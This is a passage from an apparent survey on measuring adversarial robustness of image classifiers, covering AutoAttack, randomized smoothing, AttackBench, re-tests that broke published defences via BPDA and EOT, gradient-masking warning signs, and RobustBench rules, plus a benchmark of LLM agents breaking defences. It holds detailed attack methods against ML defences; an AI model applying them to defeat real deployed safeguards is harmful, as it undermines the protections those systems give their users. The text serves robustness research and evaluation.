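pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and CE = −log p_y

Its gradient with respect to the image is:

∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σᵢ≠y pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

Every term in the gradient is zero when p_y is 1 and the other probabilities are 0. If a network gives three labels the scores 3, 1 and 0, and the first label is correct, then p_y is about 0.84 and the gradient is useful. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the ranking of the labels for any image, so the network's decisions and true robust accuracy stay the same. But the runner-up's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD stays where it started.

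The difference of logits ratio (DLR) removes the dependence on scale by dividing one difference of scores by another:

DLR = −( z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the scores 3, 1 and 0, the DLR is −2/3, and for 300, 100 and 0 it is still −2/3. It becomes positive only when the model gives a wrong label. The targeted version replaces the runner-up with a chosen label t and adjusts the denominator to match:

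DLRₜ = −( z_y − zₜ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

AutoAttack runs it against the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image.

The effect on measured accuracy can be large. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's test had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. APGD left 79.67% of the images correct when it used cross-entropy, and 41.16% when it used the targeted ratio. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before the attack made ordinary PGD work again. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the same problem with an early defence.

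The choice of loss seems to matter more than the automatic step size. With cross-entropy loss, the most successful fixed-step version of PGD left an average of 54.84% of images correctly classified across 43 models, and APGD left 54.00%. Changing APGD's loss to the untargeted ratio lowered the average to 48.53%.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the fast adaptive boundary attack (**FAB**), which searches for the smallest change to an image that flips its predicted label. At each step, it uses gradients to approximate the boundary between two labels as a flat surface and moves towards the nearest point on it. Once the label has flipped, the attack moves back towards the original image to make the change smaller. The untargeted version needs a gradient for every label at every step, which is too much computation for ImageNet's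 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore considers only the boundary between the correct label and one target label at a time.

Square Attack is a black-box attack that changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that move the model's scores towards a wrong answer. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by spoiling them. One model in the test had outputs that jumped abruptly as the image changed. FAB found no adversarial examples for this model, leaving its accuracy at the clean 79.28%, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

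That model's robust accuracy under the full AutoAttack was 18.50%. When Croce and Hein then reran Square Attack with twice the queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and this case shows that further attacks are still needed after it.

### Ten images under three attacks

Attack results are easy to combine wrongly. Suppose we test a model with three attacks on the same ten images. A tick means the model still labels the image correctly. The model mislabels image 10 even without an attack.

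| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Survives all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 4 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 5 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 6 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 7 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 8 | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| 9 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ |
| 10 | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 80% | 30% |

The classifier's average accuracy across the attacks is 67%, and its lowest accuracy against any single attack is 60%. Its measured robust accuracy is 30%, because an attacker can choose a different attack for each picture, and the classifier labels only three of the ten pictures correctly under every attack.

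Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argued for counting an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. He showed that reporting accuracy under the strongest single attack can greatly overstate robustness. If each of 100 attacks breaks a different one of 100 images, accuracy is 99% under any single attack but 0% when each image is tested against all of them.

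Real attacks overlap much more than that. On the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's table, the best single attack left 59.54% of images correctly classified, and all four together left 59.53%. Averaging the results of separate attacks can still greatly overstate robust accuracy. Another model's accuracy under the four attacks was 59.09%, 33.61%, 31.19% and 64.22%, an average of 47%, but it classified only 29.35% of images correctly under all four.

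Scoring per image also saves work, because an attack can skip images that earlier attacks have already broken. AutoAttack's software normally does this. In the example, attack A would run on nine images, B on the remaining six and C on the remaining four, for 19 runs instead of 27. The order of the attacks doesn't change the final score. However, the number of images a later attack breaks is a poor measure of its strength, because the earlier attacks have already broken the easy ones.

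### Certified accuracy and randomized smoothing

Exact proof methods like that of Katz and colleagues can't handle large networks, but randomized smoothing can, because it treats the network as a black box. It certifies a different classifier, built from the network.

To classify an image x, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. A small change to x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so p can't fall far, however strangely the network behaves. In the worst case, a change of ℓ2 length r reduces it to:

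Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label is safe as long as this stays above one half, which gives the certified radius that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25, certifying the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 requires a p of at least 97.7%. Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it from a large sample of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit. This means the certificate holds with very high probability but not with certainty. Certified accuracy at 0.5 is the share of test images that get the correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5.

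The guarantee lowers clean accuracy because the network has to classify very noisy pictures almost perfectly. Noise with σ = 0.25 spread over 3,072 values has a typical length of about 14, which is 28 times the length of the change the guarantee protects against.

The digit classifier from the start of this section is a favourable case. Its developers trained it for a different, non-random kind of proof, and its certified and attacked scores are only 0.64 points apart at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that provable defences were not yet competitive with adversarial training at large budgets. The gap between a certified score and an attacked score shows how much remains unknown about a classifier only if both scores belong to that classifier, so comparing the best certified score with the best score under attack can mislead when they come from different networks.

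Carlini and colleagues point out that a certificate covers only the particular images tested.

### Testing the attacks

Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack used, so the attacks need testing too. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six public libraries and the original authors' code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and the software kept the best adversarial example found during the run, even if the attack itself would have returned a worse one.

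Their measure of quality, optimality, covers all budgets at once. Plot the model's accuracy against ε, and let A be the area under the curve for one attack. A stronger attack has a smaller area. Let A* be the area when the strongest result on each image counts, whichever attack produced it, let ε₀ be the budget at which that combined curve reaches zero, and let ρ be the clean accuracy. Then:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

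For example, if ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 10, A* is 3 and A is 4, the optimality is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. Cinà and colleagues average optimality over models.

APGD did very well under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, scoring 97.6% in its targeted version and 97.5% in its untargeted one. The DDN attack led under ℓ2 on both data sets. The fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%, and the ℓ∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack scored 62.5%. The Carlini-Wagner score is low partly because the attack's usual settings need far more than 2,000 passes, so Cinà and colleagues had to cut its search short. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size, which supports the design of APGD.

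The differences between implementations of the same attack are more worrying. Under the ℓ1 norm (the sum of all the changes), APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with the original code and 26% with the ART library's version, which used five random starts instead of one and used up its allowance before trying the smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original untargeted APGD scored 39.1% and another library's version 97%. The original used cross-entropy and the other the logit ratio, which may explain much of the gap. A paper that reports only "accuracy under APGD" therefore omits details that can greatly change the result. In a later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) advise testers to check an implementation before relying on it.

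The ideal curve used to calculate optimality comes from the attacks in the collection, so 100% would mean matching all of them combined, and a better attack could still exist. The ranking also depends on strength across the whole range of budgets, while most robust accuracies are measured at one. AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, so it doesn't measure how much Square Attack adds.

Researchers can also study how an attack proceeds, as well as where it ends. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of 20-step PGD attacks on a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-by-28 greyscale pictures of clothing. One version was trained normally and two were trained adversarially, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Durgule reports that the loss rose in almost the same way for the two adversarially trained models, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, although their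 robust accuracies differed by 60 points. He concludes that a smooth, slowly rising loss does not measure robustness.

The comparison is weaker than it seems. The loss curves come from attacks at a budget of 0.1, where the two models scored 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are expected. The 60-point difference appears only at 0.2. Durgule's measurements of gradient direction are better evidence. At the first step, the average cosine similarity between successive gradients was 0.76 for one robust model and 0.20 for the other, so the gradients an attack follows can behave very differently in two models with nearly equal robust accuracy at 0.1.

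Durgule found that the number of steps before the first wrong label separated the models most clearly. This is partly because the two measures overlap, since robust accuracy counts the images that never fail. The study also covers only one small network and doesn't use AutoAttack. Its clearest result is that doubling the attack budget ε from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the robust accuracy of the model trained at 0.1 from 73.0% to 8.4%.

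## Re-examinations of published defences

In a re-examination, researchers again attack a defence (a model or method meant to withstand attacks) that has a published robust accuracy. A fair re-test stays within the threat model the defence's developers chose. Carlini and colleagues explain that fooling a defence with ℓ∞ changes may be useful research, but it doesn't refute a claim that the defence resists ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5. Re-tests have lowered nearly every score checked, some by a few points and some to zero.

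### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues proposed defensive distillation as a way to train a network that resists attack. It has three steps:

1. Train a first network with its scores divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before they become probabilities.
2. Use that network to relabel the training images with probabilities. A digit might get "80% a 7, 20% a 1" instead of plain "7".
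3. Train a second network on the new labels at the same temperature, then use it with T set back to 1.

The attack used to test defensive distillation on MNIST changes a few pixels so that the classifier labels a digit as a chosen wrong one. At a distillation temperature of T = 100, the attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time.

Carlini and Wagner worked out why the attack failed. The second network is trained with its scores divided by 100, so it learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. The sum of their absolute values averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in the distilled one. The attack chose pixels by how much they changed these raw scores, regardless of how much that affected the probabilities. When a label's score rises from −100 to −90, its probability stays practically zero, while a fall in the top score from 10 to 0 can change the answer. This flaw did little harm on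 ordinary networks, but the distilled network's larger scores magnified it.

Carlini and Wagner made the attack use the probabilities instead, and first divided the scores by T so that the gradients wouldn't vanish. It then succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network, changing 36 pixels on average, less than 5% of the picture. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network and needed 45 pixels. They had tuned it for distilled networks, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but there is no sign that distillation gave any protection.

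Combining several weak defences doesn't help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) describes attacks on combinations of detectors, each of which had looked effective in its own paper. The combinations were not much harder to fool than the individual detectors.

### Nine defences from one conference

By 2018 most developers tested their defences with multi-step gradient attacks, and some new defences seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine papers at that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but does not eliminate adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

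They found three forms of masking:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because some step of the computation, such as rounding, has no useful slope, or because of numerical errors.
- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the image or the network. Each gradient then reflects only one random draw.
- **Exploding and vanishing gradients** come from defences that run a network in a long loop. The gradient through the whole chain becomes enormous or shrinks to almost nothing.

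| Defence | How it works | Masking | Test set | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of 0s and 1s | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distance to neighbours | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
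| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off units at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards a more probable one | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with one from an image generator | Vanishing | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD attacks | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
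| Cascade adversarial training | Adds attacks made on an earlier model | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

(The budgets differ, so the table doesn't rank the defences.)

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the defence exactly as designed to get its output. When working backwards to compute the gradient, the attacker replaces the blocked step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Many defences put a cleaning step g in front of an ordinary classifier f, and g returns almost the same image it receives. The attacker can then treat g as if it changed nothing:

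∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ₓ f(x), evaluated at g(x)

Each step of the attack is slightly off, but over many steps the errors matter little.

Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000 when it uses ten levels. A tiny change to the pixel usually flips none of the digits, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden switch with a gradual ramp, on the backward pass only. At a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), the defence's developers had reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. The re-test gave 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding scored about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model less robust. The developers had trained the combined model against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

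The remedy for randomness is to average it out, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). If t is a random transformation of the image, the attacker draws k of them at each step and follows the average gradient:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) × Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over random draws, needed only ten draws to defeat stochastic activation pruning, whose developers had tried only a one-step attack. Random resizing's developers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". Their strongest attack left 32.8% of images correctly classified. EOT left none, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

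Defences that run in a loop require a different attack. The attacker can search only among images that the loop should leave unchanged, which avoids computing a gradient through it. This works in theory against Defense-GAN, but the real loop is imperfect and alters those images anyway. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time, making Defense-GAN the only defence they broke partially. BPDA worked much better on PixelDefend, where it reduced accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

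Neither form of adversarial training in the table relied on masking, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute either claim. The claim for the cascade version was only 16% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training scores over 70%.

### Thirteen defences that had faced adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, most of which the developers had already tested with adaptive attacks. Their own attacks defeated all thirteen at least partly. The developers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

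| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, first version | 30% | 11% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, second version | 55% | 37% |

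(The budget is 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 8/255 for the others. The last two rows allow the defence to reject 5% of clean images by mistake.)

Some of these attacks needed no new idea at all. Ensemble diversity trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong labels. Its developers had run PGD for ten steps of ε/10 each, so an attack starting from the original image could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went the same way. Tramèr and colleagues improved the attack bit by bit:

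| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Published test | 48.4% |
| Steps three times as long | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, three attempts per image | 7% |
| A second, different attack on the surviving images | 5% |
| The second attack repeated a few times | 0% |

The second attack starts from a badly distorted image that the model misclassifies, and moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original image. It found adversarial examples that PGD, which searches outward from the original, had missed.

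K-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so even a tiny change to the image can make the output jump. Between jumps the loss is nearly flat, and its gradient gives no information about the loss beyond the next jump. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. AutoAttack had left 18.50% on a version of the same defence, the model with abruptly jumping outputs in the previous section.

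Other adaptive tests failed because they used the wrong objective. Asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector per class, and its first version rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class gives a low score. Its developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors. Only one of those detectors matters for each image, so the attack wasted most of its budget on the others. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one wrong class at a time and kept the best result. They had expected this defence to hold, and thought its developers "seemed to have done everything right".

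In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020), Tramèr et al. argue that many developers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without asking what had to change. They warn that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. They therefore doubt that any automated tool can replace an attack designed by hand.

### Warning signs

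Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest gradient masking. None of them should occur if the attacks are working properly.

- **A one-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.** The multi-step attack could have taken the same step and then continued, so it must be getting stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and can run the same attack. The thermometer encoding paper contained this sign: images made to fool a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
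- **An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some images.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture.
- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.** A search that follows useful gradients should do better than 100,000 blind guesses.
- **A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.** Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one.

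Developers sometimes misread signs of gradient masking. The paper on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guess, which gives about 10% on CIFAR-10. The developers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence that their defence did not mask gradients. Tramèr and colleagues traced the inflated accuracy to a chain of logarithms and exponentials in the implementation, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing the chain and changing the loss brought accuracy at a budget of 0.031 below 20%, and repeated attacks targeting each wrong label brought it below 5%.

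They also noticed subtler signs of weak testing. The adaptive attack on one version of mixup inference, which blends each image with others before classifying it, did only slightly better than an attack that ignored the defence. An attack that takes the defence into account should nearly always do much better.

A defence can show none of these signs and still be weak. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers have come to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some cases of masking don't show them. For example, one of the thirteen defences adds noise to an image and flags the image as adversarial if the scores shift too much. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning sign in its paper, which claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Their own attack altered images so that their scores matched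 those of an ordinary image from another class, and the defence detected none of the altered images.

### One test for many models

Croce and Hein ran the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on 49 non-randomised models from recent papers. The drops from the published scores were very uneven:

| Change from published robust accuracy | Models |
|---|---|
| No drop (0.03 points higher) | 1 |
| Drop of up to 10 points | 35 |
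| Drop of 10 to 30 points | 5 |
| Drop of more than 30 points | 8 |

The median drop in robust accuracy on re-testing was about 4 percentage points. Most of the models with small drops used some form of adversarial training. The large drops changed the ranking. One CIFAR-10 model had a published score of 68.7%, far above the 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model. In the re-test it scored 36.45%, below the 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' model.

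The measured robust accuracy of a model by Wang and Zhang also depended on the attack's loss. The model had a clean accuracy of 92.82% and a published robust accuracy of 66.9%. Its accuracy was 69.62% under AutoAttack's gradient attack with the usual cross-entropy loss, so a tester who used only that attack would have confirmed the published figure. Accuracy fell to 29.73% with the targeted logit-ratio loss, and to 26.93% under all four of AutoAttack's attacks together.

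Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step. All nine scores fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

### How representative the cases are

These studies chose their defences in different ways, which affects how far the results generalise. Athalye and colleagues took every paper at one conference that met their criteria, so seven out of nine is a fair rate for that conference. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate different ideas and skipped any they expected to fail in the same way as another. They reported on every defence they initially selected, so they didn't reach thirteen breaks by leaving out failed attacks. But they often chose a defence because something about it looked doubtful. For example, ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, resembled defences that earlier attacks had already broken.

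Croce and Hein tested the broadest sample and found the least overestimation, with 13 of 49 scores more than 10 points too high. Their result may still understate the problem, because some developers never replied or couldn't supply a model.

Publication adds another bias. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. They also point out that researchers rarely consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, so attack papers tend to report several breaks at once. Failed attacks are presumably published even less often, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of all defences would fail. They do show that high robust accuracy means little until people other than the developers have tried hard to lower it. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training is the main example of a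 method that has withstood such attempts.

### Newer defences

The same errors have turned up in newer defences. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image, then cleans it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, before classification. One well-known version had a reported robust accuracy of 71.29% on CIFAR-10. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises a 2025 re-test by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier tests had computed the gradients through the diffusion model incorrectly and sampled too little of the randomness. With both errors fixed, the robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several cleaned copies. A second group independently reached the same conclusion.

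Gradient masking can also occur in adversarial training. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues (2025) found it in some runs of TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. Whether it appeared depended on settings such as the batch size and the learning rate, so the method's good record doesn't guarantee that a particular model trained with it is robust. In another study that Talluri cites, a newer attack did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

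In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without adversarial training, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. Their network passes information through coupled oscillators that start in random states. They tested it with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models that averages 20 draws, and ran several checks for gradient masking. Some of the results look reassuring. For example, the black-box Square Attack left 81.81% of images correctly classified, so it did less damage than the gradient attacks.

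Images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker who never looked at the defence therefore did better than one with full access, which is the second warning sign and means the headline figure is already about six points too high. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the score further. Their comparison with earlier randomised defences is also weak, because the best of those, the diffusion purification model, scored 71.29%.

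### Automated re-testing

Re-testing takes expert time, so Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure whether AI agents can do it. They narrowed 612,495 papers posted over ten years to 211 distinct defences with public code. They could not get most of the code to run within a few hours, often because it needed outdated software. The final benchmark has 51 working implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences that Google had rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

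The agent can receive the paper, the code, a working version of the classifier and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the clean accuracy. A perfect score is probably impossible under this rule. For instance, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and keeps just over half of that, 44.04%, under AutoAttack.

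General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try a one-step attack, and extend that attack to many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from early 2025, the agent broke 11 of the 51 real implementations and 13 of the 24 exercises. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 18 exercises but far fewer real implementations (the paper gives both six and nine). Success on the exercises therefore did not reliably predict success on real research code.

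Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and found a working one-step attack on 13. Many failures came from ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When a defence masked its gradients in a way that defeated the multi-step attack, the agent never found the right fix. Giving it the published paper that showed how to break the defence didn't significantly help.

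These scores are for models from early 2025 or before. Coding agents have since become much better at handling obstacles such as missing functions and old libraries. Attempting an attack is cheap, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the 2025 runs. An agent that could attack defences reliably would make it practical to re-test every new one, including those that no expert finds interesting enough to attack.

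## Shared benchmarks and leaderboards

Re-examinations correct published scores one defence at a time, and their results are hard to compare because budgets and attacks differ from paper to paper. A shared benchmark sets both in advance, so anyone can compare a new model with earlier ones. Researchers tried several times to build one before RobustBench, which is now the most widely used.

### Attempts before RobustBench

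Mądry and colleagues released their MNIST and CIFAR-10 models as public challenges, in which outsiders competed to lower a fixed model's score. This tests one model thoroughly, but it can't rank defences, and after a while it isn't much use for evaluating attacks either. When Croce and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 challenge, the best attack beat the second best by 0.03 percentage points, or three test images out of 10,000. Researchers had tried so many new attacks on the same few models that some attacks may have overfitted to them.

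The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted competitions for attacks and defences in 2017 and 2018. Croce and colleagues object that these competitions selected the models that best resisted specific attacks, and that each had a fixed deadline. A better attack could defeat a winning defence a few months later, but the ranking would not change.

DEEPSEC (2019), by Ling and colleagues, tested many combinations of attacks and defences on one platform. Nicholas Carlini, who worked on several of the re-examinations described above, published a critique the same year. Croce and colleagues list three of his objections:

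- DEEPSEC averaged accuracy over several attacks instead of reporting the worst case.
- It tested defences under threat models that their developers hadn't trained them for.
- It allowed excessively large changes.

Averaging makes a defence look stronger than it is, while an unsuitable threat model or an excessive budget makes it look weaker. The errors therefore differ between defences, so even their ranking is unreliable.

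Some other benchmarks used weak attacks or covered few defences. Chen and Gu ranked models by their accuracy under RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, which tended to give higher scores than the original papers. Croce and colleagues similarly criticise the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, which on CIFAR-10 covered three defences under ℓ∞ and two under ℓ2, left out some of the strongest, and in a few cases reported more robustness than the defences' developers had.

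RobustML, a public website, listed the robustness claimed for each defence next to outsiders' attempts to break that defence. It ran no attacks of its own. Adaptive attacks take a lot of expert work, outsiders submitted too few of them, and the list fell behind the field.

### How RobustBench works

Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench in 2020 to combine a standard test with outside attacks. Every model on a track is tested on the same images, with the same budget and default attack, AutoAttack. The maintainers run the test themselves on weights that the developers supply. The developers must also have published a paper on the method, but they needn't release the weights to anyone else. The maintainers may temporarily list a model without its weights as "unverified", and may later remove it.

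Each entry has two robust accuracies. The first is the score under AutoAttack, and the second, called "best known", is the lowest score any attack has produced so far. The second decides the ranking. Anyone can submit a lower score, including the model's own developers. For example, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a non-robust one, used an adaptive version of AutoAttack to lower its own score from 70.08% to 69.71%.

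Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack with fixed settings proves consistently stronger on many models while using a similar amount of computation.

ImageNet is harder to standardise than the CIFAR sets because different networks take images of different sizes. RobustBench treats the image size as part of a model's design and applies the same perturbation budget of 4/255 to every model. An attacker therefore has more pixels to change when attacking some models than others, so the scores aren't fully comparable.

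The project also includes a library of more than 80 robust models that anyone can download. Researchers can use it to test a new attack on dozens of models instead of two.

### The three exclusions

RobustBench excludes three kinds of model because a standard attack is likely to overstate their robustness.

| Excluded | Problem for a standard attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose gradients are zero almost everywhere | Gradient attacks get no information, black-box attacks are weaker, and BPDA needs a substitute function chosen by hand | Thermometer encoding |
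| Models with random outputs | Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and averaging over many draws doesn't always fix this | ME-Net, mixup inference |
| Models that solve an optimization problem for each test image | Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or takes too much computation, so testers have to design special losses | Defense-GAN |

Random outputs also make robust accuracy harder to define. The formula assumes that a classifier always gives the same picture the same label. If the label can change between runs, testers have to decide whether one wrong answer in ten counts as a failure, and they may not all decide the same way.

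Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and discourage research on the excluded methods. They think reliable scores matter more than including every defence, and they promise to relax the rules once someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models. The re-examinations support this choice, since most defences of the excluded kinds turned out to be much less robust than claimed.

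But the rules do bias the leaderboard. Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee from random noise, so the usual version breaks the second rule. So does the oscillator network of Habibi and colleagues. Its reported score of 76.63% is higher than any on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, though it is known to be an overestimate. Croce and colleagues note that the best entries are variants of adversarial training with PGD. This is partly because that method works well, and partly because the rules exclude many of its competitors.

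Models with proven robustness guarantees can appear on the leaderboard if they follow the same rules as other models. RobustBench lists one small CIFAR-10 network with a robust accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack and a proven minimum of 32.24%, so AutoAttack's estimate for that network is at most 0.4 percentage points too high. The network's developers trained it to be easy to verify, so this result is only weak evidence about AutoAttack's accuracy on other models.

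### The reliability flag

A model can satisfy all three rules and still get an inflated score. Xiao and colleagues claimed 52.4% robust accuracy for their k-winners-take-all network, but AutoAttack, the standard test, lowered this to 18.50%. More than ten points of the drop came from the black-box Square Attack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%.

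AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 images on CIFAR-10) after the gradient attacks have finished. RobustBench marks entries that trigger the warning as potentially unreliable, and its maintainers look for a stronger attack.

Only one other entry on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard has the mark. It adds a neural ODE block, a layer whose output comes from solving a differential equation, to a robust network from an earlier paper. The new model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for the earlier network lowered this to 64.20%. The earlier network scores 66.56%, so the block appeared to raise robust accuracy by almost five points but may have lowered it by more than two.

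The flag can miss a problem because it only compares Square Attack with the gradient attacks. If a defence makes both kinds of attack less effective, the gap between them may stay small. The column also reads "unknown" for about 30 of the 98 robust models.

### Scores by year

The table gives each year's highest best-known score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. The last column leaves out models trained on extra photographs.

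| Year | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best without extra photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
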